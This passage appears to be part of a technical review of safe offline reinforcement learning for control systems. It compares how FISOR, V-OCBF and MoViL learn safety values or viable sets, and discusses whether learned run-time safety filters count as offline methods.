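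The average is the right quantity for rewards, but it still overstates state-wise safety. If the gust causes a failure one time in four, Q is 0.5 and the action counts as safe, whereas the strict definition with disturbances would give it a value of −1.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents FISOR, which learns Q and the state value separately. V-OCBF, by Tayal and colleagues, has only one network and applies the expectile directly to the values of the recorded next states. Tayal and colleagues argue that favouring the best outcomes suits systems without randomness, and that an expectile is less sensitive to a rare lucky transition than a strict maximum. The second claim is true when lucky transitions are rare, but when half the outcomes are lucky, the estimate is still 0.8.

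### What discounting does to the value

The recursion has many wrong solutions. Any constant c at or below the lowest margin satisfies it, because min{ℓ, c} = c. For example, if no margin is below −5, a network that returns −5 everywhere fits every recorded transition perfectly and declares every state unsafe. An exact calculation avoids this by starting from B = ℓ, since after k sweeps B is then the worst margin over the next k steps. A network that starts from random values and changes a little at a time can still settle on a wrong solution.

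The usual remedy, which Jaime Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a discount factor γ:

B(x) = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), max over u of B(x′) }.

The update is now a contraction, meaning that each sweep multiplies the largest gap between any two candidate functions by at most γ, so repeated sweeps converge to the same solution from any starting point. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) had used discounting for the same purpose. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the contraction property guarantees that temporal-difference learning, the step-by-step updating that Q-learning uses, converges to a unique solution.

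That solution is no longer the safety value. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. The discounted value is then the worst margin up to a random ending, averaged over possible endings. At γ = 0.99, the ending comes after about 100 steps on average, so a failure further ahead than that often falls after the ending and is not counted.

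Suppose the margin is 1 until a certain and permanent failure at −1. The true safety value is −1 from the start. The discounted value is 1 − 2γ one step before the failure, and k steps before it is

1 − 2γᵏ.

At γ = 0.99, the value is −0.81 ten steps before failure and just above zero at 69 steps, so a state bound to fail in 69 or more steps scores as safe. The threshold is 7 steps at γ = 0.9 and 693 at γ = 0.999.

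The horizon is measured in steps, so its length in seconds depends on how often the controller acts. For the braking vehicle at d = 4 and v = 4, the true value is −1. At 10 steps per second and γ = 0.99, the discounted value is −0.73, which correctly marks the vehicle as unable to stop in time. At 50 steps per second and the same γ, the value for the same vehicle is +0.08, which wrongly marks it as safe.

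Discounting can only raise the value, because it replaces part of a minimum with the current margin, which is never lower than that minimum. With an exact discounted value, some doomed states may therefore count as safe, but viable states never count as unsafe.

### Ways around the discount

The simplest correction is a larger γ, but Chen and colleagues point out that the value is accurate only as γ approaches 1, where the contraction weakens. Shrinking an error to 1% of its size takes about 460 sweeps at γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 at γ = 0.999. Their alternative follows each trajectory for a random number of steps, takes the worst margin observed, and only sometimes includes the network's own estimate for the end of that stretch. They use this to evaluate a single policy from its own trajectories. In a dataset from many controllers, long stretches would reflect what each controller did, and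 the learner would lose some of the benefit of combining the best parts of different trajectories.

The size of the margins also matters. Keswani and colleagues score acceptable states as 1 and violations as −25 (in the sign convention used here). With γ = 0.99, the discounted value k steps before a failure would be 1 − 26γᵏ, which is positive only when the failure is at least 325 steps away.

Another option is to move the threshold. In *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) give a reward of 1 for every step without a violation and end the episode at the first violation. With γ = 0.99, a viable state has a value of 100 and a state doomed in k steps has a value of 100(1 − γᵏ). Any threshold between 100 and the value of the doomed state that lasts longest separates the two groups. If no doomed state lasts more than 10 steps, doomed states have values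 of at most 9.6, and even a poorly trained network can separate them from viable ones. If some last 500 steps, their values reach 99.3, and the network has to be accurate to within about 0.3. In their tests, Tan and colleagues trained a pole-balancing controller online and set the threshold at 50, which is again the value of a state doomed in 69 steps.

*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) discounts each margin itself, so a margin t steps ahead counts as γᵗℓ. Because γᵗ is positive, the discount does not change the margin's sign, and in the example above the value k steps before failure is −γᵏ, which is always negative. But that value is −0.5 at 69 steps before failure and only −0.05 at 298, while a state that stays safe forever has a value of exactly 0. A small fitting error can therefore give the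 wrong sign to a state many steps before failure. *Contract2Reach* (2026) obtains a contraction without a discount by dividing the problem into small steps, and its solution converges to the original safety value.

### FISOR: choosing which actions to imitate

FISOR uses the safety value to train a policy. It first uses the discounted recursion to learn Q(x, u) and B(x) from the recorded transitions, with an expectile of 0.9. It then learns reward values separately with the method of Kostrikov and colleagues. From the reward values, it computes each recorded action's advantage, the amount by which the action's expected reward exceeds the estimated value of the state.

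The policy learns by weighted imitation, copying each recorded action in proportion to its weight. In a state with B(x) ≥ 0, an action has zero weight if Q(x, u) is negative, and otherwise its weight grows exponentially with its reward advantage. In a state with B(x) < 0, the weight does not depend on reward and is highest for the actions with the highest Q.

Suppose three actions occur equally often in a viable state. Their safety values Q are 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2, and their reward advantages are 0, 1 and 3. The third action has the highest reward advantage, but its weight is zero because it leaves the viable set. If the advantages are not rescaled, the other two have weights of 1 and e (about 2.7), so the policy learns to take the first action 27% of the time and the second 73%.

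FISOR keeps the safety value separate from the reward values, whereas *Bridging Safety and Performance in Autonomous Systems using Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses a single value function for the best reward achievable without breaking the constraints.

FISOR's policy is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action in several steps. Such a model can represent separate groups of good actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A policy that outputs an average action with some random variation might steer toward the obstacle instead. The policy must also behave very differently on either side of the viable set's boundary. Zheng and colleagues found that a simpler policy had higher costs in all six tasks they tested.

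During operation, the policy proposes 16 actions and FISOR selects the one with the best safety value. In the example above, the 16 proposals include the first action 99% of the time, and FISOR then always selects it. This selection can therefore undo most of what the policy learned about reward. Zheng and colleagues found that more proposals made the behaviour more cautious.

The rule for doomed states also matters. Without it, average cost on one navigation task rose from 0.83 to 4.00 times the limit. This may be partly because the learned viable set leaves out some viable states, from which the robot can still recover if it has learned how to act there.

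### V-OCBF: a barrier function for a quadratic program

V-OCBF uses the value as a barrier function, in these steps:

1. For each recorded transition, compute the target (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), B(x′)}, and train B towards it with the expectile loss.
2. Separately, train a model of the dynamics on the same transitions. It predicts the next state as x + (f(x) + g(x)u)Δt, where Δt is the length of a time step.
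3. During operation, compute L_f B and L_g B from the slope of B and the learned f and g.
4. Solve the quadratic program from the first section, with a reference controller that imitates the data.

The first step needs no dynamics model, because the recorded next state already shows the effect of the action. A model could also predict next states for unrecorded actions, but those predictions might be wrong, and B would learn from the errors. When Tayal and colleagues trained a barrier function with the learned dynamics, the share of safe episodes in their vehicle task fell from 98% to 95%.

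Recorded actions also obey the limits of the real brakes and motors, so those limits enter B through the data. In case no allowed input satisfies the barrier condition, V-OCBF also adds a slack variable s, which loosens the constraint at a price. The program becomes

minimise ‖u − π_ref(x)‖² + λs² subject to L_f B(x) + L_g B(x) u + κ(B(x)) + s ≥ 0.

This always has a solution, but the solution may violate the original barrier condition. The slack allows a small violation even when a safe input exists. For example, if the vehicle that sets its speed directly has a limit of 1 metre per second and a requested speed of 2, the filter returns 1.01 when λ = 100. Tayal and colleagues report that the slack stayed close to zero in their experiments.

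A discounted B causes a subtler problem in the filter. In the example with a failure k steps ahead, B = 1 − 2γᵏ falls a little with every step, whatever the controller does. Far from the failure, B is well above zero and the barrier condition allows a slow decline, so the filter need not react, even though failure is already unavoidable. Closer to the failure, the allowed decline shrinks until no action can satisfy the condition, and the slack has to make up the difference.

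The vehicle task shows that such horizons are realistic. The vehicle moves at 0.6 units per second, turns at up to 1 radian per second, and must avoid an obstacle with a radius of 0.2. Its tightest turning circle has a radius of 0.6, so if it heads straight for the obstacle's centre, it must start to turn 0.53 units away. Just inside that distance, even the tightest turn ends in a collision after about 0.72 seconds, or 72 steps of 0.01 seconds. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value would be positive for some of these states where a collision is unavoidable. Tayal and colleagues say only that γ should be close to 1. They describe the learned function as unverified, so it is a candidate certificate by the definition used here.

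### MoViL: nested sets instead of a value

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop the discounted value. Their method, MoViL, asks only whether the system can stay safe for k steps, and then increases k. Let K₀ be the set of states that are not violations. Each later set is

Kₖ₊₁ = the states in Kₖ from which some action surely leads back into Kₖ.

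K₁ contains the states that can stay safe for one more step, K₂ those that can stay safe for two, and so on. No set is larger than the one before. Wang and Zhang prove that the states in all of these sets are exactly the viable set if K₀ is closed, the allowed actions form a closed and bounded set, and outcomes change continuously with the state and action. The calculation needs no discount because it always starts from K₀.

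To learn these sets from data, MoViL trains a new network for each layer. It labels a recorded transition 1 if the transition involves no violation and its next state belongs to the previous set, and 0 otherwise. The network estimates the probability of label 1 in each state, and the state stays in the set if this probability is at least 0.1. A state can therefore drop out when only 3 of 40 similar transitions are labeled 1, although those 3 may show a real way to stay safe.

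The labels are 0 or 1 in every layer, so the distinction between safe and unsafe does not fade with distance the way a discounted value does. Training uses an expectile parameter of 0.995, which gives far more weight to labels of 1. A separate set of trajectories is then used to correct the resulting bias in the probabilities.

MoViL cannot restore a state it removes by mistake, and the removal may cause it to remove the states that lead there too. It therefore keeps any recorded state that was followed by k safe steps, whatever the network predicts. A state kept by mistake does less damage, because a later layer can still remove it. Wang and Zhang also prove a recovery theorem, assuming that outcomes are not random, which a later section examines.

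When transitions are random, a state can still pass as safe through luck. If a state's only action succeeds 15% of the time, the state passes the threshold of 0.1 in every layer, even though the system would almost certainly fail within a few steps. To reduce this risk, MoViL trains two more networks after the last layer to estimate the probability that a particular action leads safely into the final learned sets, and uses the lower of the two estimates.

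In operation, a simple policy trained to imitate the best-rewarded fifth of the recorded trajectories with a total cost of at most 10 first proposes an action. If the estimated probability of safety is at least 0.99, MoViL carries out the action. Otherwise it generates nine slightly altered versions and chooses whichever of the ten actions has the lowest predicted cost. The chosen action does not have to pass the safety check, and it may be the original proposal if no altered version has a lower predicted cost. The cost prediction also assumes that the behaviour policy takes over afterwards, although it does not.

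MoViL also has a horizon, because it has to stop at some layer K. The last set contains every state from which the system can survive K steps, including those from which it must fail soon after. Training stops when the share of held-out states remaining in the set has almost stopped shrinking, or after 100 layers in the main experiments. This stopping rule works if the number of states from which failure is unavoidable declines steadily with the horizon, but it would miss a small group of states from which the system must fail in 150 steps.

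### The Dubins-car test

Wang and Zhang tested the learned sets on a Dubins car, a simple model of a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car moved at 1 unit per second, could turn at up to 1 radian per second, and had to avoid a circular obstacle with a radius of 0.8. The time step was 0.1 seconds. Because this system has only three variables, they could compute a reference for the viable set numerically and check the learned sets against it.

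MoViL and FISOR learned from the same 200,000 recorded transitions. A third method, by El-Hajj and colleagues, used the true dynamics. The test covered 60,000 states, half spread evenly and half in a ring around the obstacle. Overlap is the number of states in both the learned set and the reference set, divided by the number in at least one of them. The figures are averages over three training runs.

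| Method | Overlap | Unsafe states accepted | Viable states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| El-Hajj and colleagues | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

MoViL's set was the closest to the reference, but it accepted about one unsafe state in 240, so a car that relied on it might occasionally enter a state from which it could not avoid the obstacle. FISOR's set accepted no unsafe states. Its entire loss of overlap came from rejecting 5.52% of the viable states, which would lead a car to take some unnecessary detours.

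Wang and Zhang correctly observe that the zero level of FISOR's discounted value does not mark the true boundary of the viable set, but discounting alone would make the set too large, and FISOR's set was too small. The expectile is a more likely cause. Suppose a car needs several correct actions in a row, and a quarter of the recorded actions are correct at each step. Success has a value of 1, and every incorrect action leads to a value of −1. The 0.9-expectile is then 0.5 one step before success, 0.13 two steps before and −0.16 three steps before. That last state is viable, but its negative value puts it outside the set. MoViL resets its labels to 0 or 1 after each layer, so its estimates do not decline this way.

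The test also provides little evidence about discounting because its horizons are short. By the same geometry, a car that can no longer avoid the obstacle hits it within about ten steps. MoViL's results fit this estimate: its overlap passed 99% at the eighth layer and levelled off around the tenth. A discount of 0.99 does little harm over ten steps. A faster car or a shorter time step would have been a harder test of Wang and Zhang's main argument against discounted values.

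The data were also unusually favourable. Steering was random or at its limits, and many trajectories started near the obstacle, so the records included many collisions and last-moment escapes. Logs from careful drivers would contain few of either. A backward calculation from such logs can miss a danger because no recorded transition leads into it, or reject a viable state because the logs don't include the sharp turn that would have avoided a collision.

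## Whether a method that filters actions during operation is still offline

V-OCBF and MoViL learn only from a fixed dataset, before the system runs. But at every step of operation, V-OCBF solves a quadratic program, and MoViL checks a proposed action and sometimes replaces it. Researchers disagree about whether such methods count as safe offline reinforcement learning or as safety filters trained on offline data.

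The usual definition of offline reinforcement learning allows either answer. Levine and colleagues describe the problem as learning the best possible policy from a dataset that cannot grow. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, similarly define the safe version as maximising expected reward within safety constraints, using only a static dataset. The answer depends on whether a reader judges the method by the policy it produces or only by where its data came from.

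Researchers used to call the field batch reinforcement learning, and their terms were more precise about the data. A pure batch is complete before learning starts, while a growing batch gains new experience from the learner between rounds of training. "Offline" now normally means a pure batch, but neither term specifies what a controller may compute while it runs.

### How researchers sort the methods

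The disagreement shows mainly in how researchers classify each other's methods. Tayal and colleagues review safe offline reinforcement learning and barrier functions learned offline under separate headings, and call the second complementary to the first. They then present V-OCBF as "a framework for learning safe control policies from offline datasets", with the barrier function as an intermediate step. In the title they instead refer to safety filters, and in the conclusion to learning barrier functions.

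Each description fits a different stage of building the method. Training produces a barrier function B. B, the dynamics model and the quadratic program together form a filter, and the filter combined with a reference controller is a policy. In the abstract published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Tayal and colleagues contrast V-OCBF with "existing Safe Offline RL methods", which they say mostly limit expected cost.

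Wang and Zhang classify V-OCBF less hesitantly, listing it under offline safe reinforcement learning in the same paragraph as CPQ and COptiDICE. Their review sorts methods by how they bring safety into a policy's learning or execution, so its scope includes run-time filters. The 2026 paper on latent-space motion planning mentioned earlier also puts V-OCBF under offline safe reinforcement learning.

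### The case for a strict definition

On the strict view, safe offline reinforcement learning must produce a policy trained to maximize reward under constraints, so a certificate that needs a reference controller, a dynamics model and a solver does not qualify.

The best argument for this view is that V-OCBF never uses the recorded rewards, and it seems odd to call a method reinforcement learning for a task if it ignores what the task rewards. V-OCBF trains its barrier function and dynamics model on recorded states, actions and next states, plus the designer's safety margin. The reference controller in the experiments imitates the recorded actions. Reversing the sign of every reward in the dataset would not change V-OCBF's controller, but CPQ and FISOR would learn very different policies, and MoViL would imitate a different fifth of the low-cost trajectories.

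A filter is also designed to work with different controllers, and Tayal and colleagues say that theirs works with any reference controller. The same filter could therefore be paired with a controller that moves the robot quickly, slowly or not at all, so its makers cannot say how well the robot will do its job until someone supplies the controller.

Even a perfect filter with a good reference controller may perform worse than a constrained learner could. Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a short passage or by a long detour, and part of the passage is too narrow to pass safely. A reference controller trained only for speed enters the passage. The safe action closest to driving on is to stand still, so the filter stops the robot before the narrow section. The robot may then wait there forever, because the filter compares only the actions available now and ignores whether they lead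 to the goal. A learner that maximised reward under the same safety constraint would have compared the two routes and taken the detour.

The last argument is a practical one, that a filter relying on a dynamics model can fail in ways that a single trained network cannot. In the vehicle task, V-OCBF kept 98.3% of episodes safe with learned dynamics and 99.5% with the true dynamics, so errors in the model may account for some of the remaining collisions. The quadratic program can also have no solution, so V-OCBF needs a slack variable. An engineer choosing a method from a benchmark table would want to know which entries need a dynamics model and a solver in addition to a trained network.

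### The case for looking only at access to data

On the data-access view, a method is offline if it learns nothing from new interaction. Computation during operation does not affect this classification, since every policy has to read the current state and compute an action.

The combination of filter and reference controller is itself a function from states to actions. For the vehicle that sets its speed directly, the filtered controller is

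π(d) = min{ π_ref(d), 0.5(d − 1) },

which needs no solver at all. More generally, write a for L_f B(x) + κ(B(x)) and b for L_g B(x). If there is only one barrier condition and the inputs have no limits, the filter's answer to an unsafe request is

u = π_ref − (a + b π_ref) bᵀ / ‖b‖².

When d = 3 and the requested speed is 2, a = 1 and b = −1, so the formula gives a speed of 1, as before. A solver is useful when there are several conditions or limits on the input, but it still computes a fixed function of the state.

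Researchers who work with run-time checks often write the proposed action and the check together as a single policy. Wang and Zhang, for example, call MoViL's proposal, check and fallback together the "deployed policy". The fallback uses the same random alterations of the proposal at every step, so the same state always leads to the same action.

Methods that everyone accepts as offline also need substantial computation or feedback at run time. FISOR generates 16 actions with a diffusion model and picks the one with the best safety value. According to *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), generating an action this way takes at least ten passes through the network, even with faster sampling techniques. The constrained decision transformer needs to observe the reward and cost after every step, while V-OCBF doesn't.

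Another objection to the strict view comes from copying the filtered controller. Suppose an engineer runs the controller on 100,000 recorded states, saves the actions it returns, and trains a network to reproduce them. The network needs no solver, is trained without new interaction, and behaves like the filtered controller apart from some copying errors. If the run-time solver were the reason to exclude V-OCBF, this copy would count as offline reinforcement learning and the more accurate original would not.

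The argument about reward is harder to answer. Defenders of the data-access view can point out that V-OCBF learns its barrier function using a recursion over recorded transitions and the expectile loss of an offline reinforcement learning method, with the safety margin in place of the reward. They can also replace the imitating controller with one trained for reward on the same dataset, so that the combination would respond to a change in the rewards. A filter can therefore be part of a safe offline reinforcement learning system, but neither reply settles what to call the filter on its own.

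### Removing the run-time part

Defenders of the strict view could stop objecting to run-time computation and instead judge a method by what remains when its run-time check is removed. Removing FISOR's final selection leaves a policy that learned to pursue reward inside the viable set, whereas removing V-OCBF's filter leaves plain imitation, which kept only 49% of episodes safe in the vehicle task.

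This test clearly separates the two methods, but MoViL falls between them. Without the check, MoViL imitates trajectories with high reward and low cost. Wang and Zhang tested this version on eight tasks and found that it earned more reward than the full method, while its average cost came close to the limit. Imitating trajectories within budget is a standard baseline in safe offline reinforcement learning, so this version would count as an offline policy. However, Wang and Zhang aim for zero violations, which requires the check. Whether MoViL counts as offline therefore depends on which definition of safety the test uses.

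### Four questions instead of one

The graded view replaces a single label with a description of when the data were gathered, when the learned parameters changed, what the system computes at each step of operation, and how its settings were chosen.

Three further methods are test cases for these distinctions. One version of diffusion-regularised constrained offline reinforcement learning (DRCORL), by Guo and colleagues, runs the unfinished policy a few times during training. Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), by Wachi and colleagues, trains a constrained decision transformer offline and then adjusts its targets on the live system. The adaptive shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) changes while the policy learns online.

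| Method | Data gathered | Parameters updated | Computed at each step | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ | Before learning | Before operation | One pass through a network | Budget fixed before training |
| FISOR | Before learning | Before operation | 16 proposals and a choice by safety value | Fixed before operation |
| Constrained decision transformer | Before learning | Before operation | An action from recent history and remaining targets | Targets set by the user |
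| V-OCBF | Before learning | Before operation | Reference action, dynamics model, quadratic program | Fixed before operation |
| MoViL | Before learning | Before operation | Proposal and check, with a fallback | One threshold chosen after test runs |
| DRCORL with rollouts | Before and during training | During training, partly from new data | One pass through a network | Reward weighting compared in test runs |
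| PLS | Before learning, then in live episodes | Network before operation, models of reward and cost afterwards | As for the decision transformer | Targets tuned on live episodes |
| Adaptive shielding | During learning | Policy and shield, during interaction | Policy's action, limited by the shield | Risk threshold set by the user |

Under the data-access view, the first five methods are offline and the last three are not. Under the strict view, CPQ and the constrained decision transformer clearly qualify and V-OCBF does not. FISOR qualifies if choosing among the policy's own proposals counts as part of the policy, and MoViL is disputed for the reason given above.

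Which column matters depends on the user. A hospital that wants no experiments on patients needs to know when the data were gathered. Anyone who has verified a certificate needs to know whether its parameters can still change, because the proof covers only the version they checked. The fourth column matters for choosing the onboard computer, and the last for judging whether someone else could reproduce a published score using only recorded data.

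The graded view also has a drawback, because four answers about a method do not settle whether a benchmark should admit it. The four questions also leave out what the designer knew beforehand. Robey and colleagues, for example, assumed known dynamics. A learner with an exact model of the dynamics could simulate as many new trajectories as it needed, so the fixed dataset would hardly limit it.

### A few trial runs during training

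DRCORL first trains a diffusion model to imitate the behaviour policy. It then trains a simpler and faster policy to earn reward while staying close to that imitation. At each update, it compares the policy's estimated cost with the budget. If the budget is 10 and the slack is 20%, it updates the policy only to raise reward when the estimate is below 8, and only to lower cost when the estimate is above 12. Between 8 and 12, it combines the two update directions, and if they conflict, it first removes from each the part that works against the other.

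The whole process therefore depends on the cost estimate. In the fully offline version, networks trained on the dataset estimate the cost at a random batch of recorded states. To be cautious, Guo and colleagues train four networks and use their average plus two standard deviations. If all four underestimate the cost, this margin may not make up for the error. For example, a policy with a true cost of 13 might get an estimate of 7, and training would then keep optimizing for reward.

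An appendix to the paper describes a "hybrid" version. The learner may use a simulator to measure the cost, or it may run the current policy for a limited number of trajectories, either to measure its cost or to improve the networks. Guo and colleagues argue that the problem is still offline reinforcement learning because the number of trajectories is strictly limited, and that it would become fully online if the number were unlimited. The main benchmark table has one column for their method and does not label it as offline or hybrid.

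Limiting the number of new trajectories does not make the learning offline, because they still change the policy, even if they are used only to choose whether the next update optimizes for reward or for lower cost. In older terminology, this is growing-batch learning with a slowly growing batch. The number of new trajectories may not be small, either. The paper's settings specify 2,050 updates, so one trial run per update would add about as many trajectories as an average DSRL dataset contains.

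The claim is still partly reasonable, because a learner that needs 20 trial runs is much closer to offline learning than one that needs a million, and a user who can supervise 20 runs would want to know that. Where the runs take place also matters. A half-trained policy can crash in a simulator without harm, but running it on a real road is the kind of experiment that offline learning is supposed to avoid. A description such as "offline with 20 trial runs in simulation" would be more informative than either label alone.

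### Tuning two inputs on live episodes

PLS is harder to classify because its policy network never changes after offline training. The network is a constrained decision transformer, and the reward and cost it achieves can differ from the targets it is given. In tests by Wachi and colleagues, some trained networks exceeded their cost targets, some stayed far below them, and some did either, depending on the target.

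Wachi and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions including nearly deterministic transitions, the difference between target and actual returns is approximately a smooth random function of the targets. The typical size of this difference shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded trajectories and grows with the square of the episode length. Because the function is smooth, a trial at one pair of targets also gives information about nearby pairs.

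PLS uses this to search for good targets on the live system:

1. Start with a pair of targets that is known to be safe.
2. Run the policy with these targets for some episodes and measure the average reward and cost.
3. Fit two Gaussian processes to all measurements so far, one for reward and one for cost. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a value at every untried pair, together with a standard deviation.
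4. Mark further pairs as safe if the upper bound on their cost is within the budget, and try the most uncertain pair that could help to extend the safe region.
5. When the uncertainty is small enough, choose among the safe pairs the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

The upper bound on cost is the prediction plus α standard deviations, with

α = √( 2 ln( N j² π² / (6Δ) ) ),

where N is the number of candidate pairs, j is the round, Δ is the allowed probability of failure, and π is the number 3.14. With 100 candidates and Δ = 0.05, α is about 5 in round 10, which is very cautious. The method also assumes that the cost changes by at most L per unit of distance between pairs. If the budget is 20, the upper bound at one pair is 14 and L is 2, then all pairs within a distance of 3 count as safe.

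The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, every pair that PLS tries has an expected cost within the budget. This combines two earlier definitions of safety, a cost budget and a high-probability bound. The weak point is the first pair, because a low cost target does not prove that the first live episodes will be safe. Wachi and colleagues say that a safe first pair is easy to find by choosing low targets, but their own tests show that a network can exceed its cost target. They also acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments may occur in practice because accurate Gaussian processes are not always available.

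On nine simulated robot tasks with a cost budget of 20, the constrained decision transformer exceeded the budget on two. Its targets were set in the usual way, with the reward target at the highest recorded reward and the cost target at the budget. PLS used the same network configuration and stayed within the budget on all nine tasks. On the task where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, PLS lowered the average cost from 2.23 to 0.77 times the budget, while the reward fell only from 0.47 to 0.41.

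PLS is hard to classify under the data-access view because the answer depends on what counts as learning. By the definition used here, PLS learns online, because it updates its Gaussian process models with new data and uses them to change how the robot behaves. This learning involves very little data and only two adjustable numbers, which are inputs to a network that finished training before the first live episode. Wachi and colleagues also describe PLS as offline policy learning followed by online evaluation and adaptation. Their comparison with six offline methods is uneven because only PLS could learn from live episodes.

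A related problem arises within a single episode. In the first section's example, a vehicle re-estimates its braking limit on a wet road from its last few stops, which counts as online learning. A vehicle controlled by a transformer that takes those stops as input could estimate the same limit without changing any parameter. The two vehicles might then drive identically, but only the first would count as learning online. It also helps to distinguish methods by whether the adaptation outlasts the episode. The transformer loses its estimate when the history is cleared, whereas PLS keeps its measurements from one episode to the next.

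### A shield that keeps learning

Brorholt and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the dataset shield of Galesloot and colleagues, apply a method based on that shield while a policy learns by trial and error. The program counts transitions as they occur, narrows the probability intervals, and recomputes the shield from time to time. As before, the user has to know which transitions are possible.

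They call the earlier setting offline because its dataset is fixed, and describe the new one as a single online procedure in which the estimates, the shield and the policy all change. They base this distinction on the data, not on the fact that the adaptive shield blocks actions at run time.

Which shield is sensible also depends on whether new data will arrive. Suppose an action has a probability between 10% and 30% of leading to an unsafe state, and the user accepts at most 20%. A robust shield assumes 30% and forbids the action, while an optimistic shield assumes 10% and allows it. With a fixed dataset, only the robust shield makes sense, because nobody will correct the estimate before the policy goes into use. If the learner collects its own data, however, a robust shield may keep the action forbidden even if its true risk is 12%, because no new records of the action arrive to narrow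 the interval. With an optimistic shield, the learner would soon discover the true risk, but the shield would also have allowed the action if that risk had been 28%.

Brorholt and colleagues also object to the alternative of collecting plenty of data first and computing the shield afterwards, because it ignores safety during data collection, which they consider hardly acceptable in real applications. The objection applies to offline learning in general. An offline learner causes no accidents during training, but someone had to operate the system to collect the data, and the unsafe transitions that make a dataset informative may have been real accidents. This usually matters less for driving logs and hospital records, since the driving and the treatment would have taken place anyway.

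A system can also combine offline and online learning. Brorholt and colleagues mention recent work that computes a robust shield from data collected offline, then lets a policy learn online while the shield restricts its actions. V-OCBF could be used the same way, with a reference controller that continues to learn while the filter stays fixed. Neither "offline" nor "online" describes these systems as a whole, so the four questions have to be answered separately for the certificate and the policy.

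### Settings chosen by trial and error

A method can formally satisfy the data-access view and still depend on live trials to choose its settings. Offline methods have many settings, such as the discount factor, the expectile and the weight on cost. If an engineer trains 20 versions with different settings, runs each for 20 episodes and keeps the best, the final choice is based on 400 episodes of new interaction. The engineer uses these data to choose between sets of trained parameters, though not to update them.

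MoViL has settings of both kinds. It chooses the number of layers and corrects its probabilities with held-back records, which a user with only a dataset could also do. But to set the threshold for keeping a state in the learned set, Wang and Zhang tried several values on three tasks and measured the reward and cost of the resulting policies. On a drone task, raising the threshold from 0.005 to 0.2 reduced the cost considerably but also reduced the reward, and at 0.3 the cost rose again. On a car task, the reward dropped once the threshold exceeded 0.1. They adopted 0.1 as a reasonable balance.

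This is a mild case because they used the same threshold on all 17 benchmark tasks. For the other 14, it was a default value from elsewhere, as it would have to be for a real user. Tuning it separately on every task would be more serious. Guo and colleagues similarly used measured performance to compare three schedules for the weight on reward.

Tuning by trial runs provides the same kind of information as PLS, since both use live episodes to choose among already trained policies. However, PLS tries a candidate only if its model predicts that the candidate is safe, and it reports the live episodes as part of the method. An engineer who tunes by hand usually runs every candidate, including the dangerous ones, and may not count the runs. In a simulator, this only makes the published scores too optimistic. On a real robot, a supposedly offline method tuned this way could expose people to more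 risk than PLS.

### What to call a learned filter

V-OCBF is offline whether or not it solves a quadratic program at each step, so the strict view is wrong about the word "offline". Methods that everyone calls offline vary widely in how much they compute at run time, and a filtered controller can be copied into an ordinary network without any new data.

The strict view is stronger on the term "reinforcement learning", because a filter that ignores reward solves only the safety half of the problem. "A safety filter learned offline" describes V-OCBF accurately and is close to Tayal and colleagues' title. The full name, safe offline reinforcement learning, fits the combination of filter and reference controller if the controller also learned to pursue reward from the fixed dataset. MoViL meets this condition, at least loosely, because it uses reward to select the trajectories it imitates. V-OCBF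 as tested does not, because its reference controller copies all the recorded behaviour, good and bad.

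## What experiments show about filters and trained policies

A benchmark table gives one safety score for a complete controller. V-OCBF's controller combines a policy that imitates the data with a filter that corrects the policy's actions. If nearly all of the safety comes from the filter, V-OCBF's rank relative to FISOR is weak evidence of which policy learned more from the data.

### The vehicle test

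Tayal and colleagues tested V-OCBF on a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed past a round obstacle and can only steer. They recorded 1,500 trajectories with random steering, trained every method on them, and evaluated each over 500 episodes and five random seeds. In the table, "cloning" is plain imitation of the recorded actions, and BEAR-Lag is an offline method that limits cost with a Lagrange multiplier.

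| Policy | Run-time filter | Safe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | None | 48.9% | 20.5 |
| BEAR-Lag | None | 65.1% | 13.9 |
| COptiDICE | None | 68.9% | 15.3 |
| Cloning | Robey and colleagues | 92.5% | 44.6 |
| Cloning | Castañeda and colleagues | 92.9% | 48.2 |
| Cloning | Tabbara and Sibai | 93.6% | 49.7 |
| FISOR | Choice among its own proposals | 95.8% | 52.3 |
| Cloning | V-OCBF | 98.3% | 54.9 |

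Five rows use the same kind of cloned policy, so the differences between them come from the filter. V-OCBF's filter prevented about 97% of the cloned policy's failures. The policy could contribute very little because it was cloned from random steering, which contained no information about how to avoid the obstacle or reach the goal. The test therefore shows how much a filter can help a controller that has not learned to avoid the obstacle. With a competent controller, the filter would have fewer failures to prevent.

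The vehicle earns more reward the closer it is to the goal, but it stops earning reward once it collides. A safer controller therefore usually collects reward for longer, so the reward column is not separate evidence of good navigation.

FISOR failed in 4.2% of episodes and V-OCBF in 1.7%, a gap well above the variation between seeds. Tayal and colleagues attribute the gap to FISOR's lack of an explicit safety filter. They may be right, but the two controllers also differ in their policies and in how they estimate safety, and FISOR already uses its safety value to choose among the actions it proposes at run time. The expectile setting explains only part of the gap. V-OCBF failed in 1.7% of episodes with a setting of 0.99, 2.3% at 0.9 (the value FISOR's designers use) and 3.5% at 0.5 (which gives ordinary averages).

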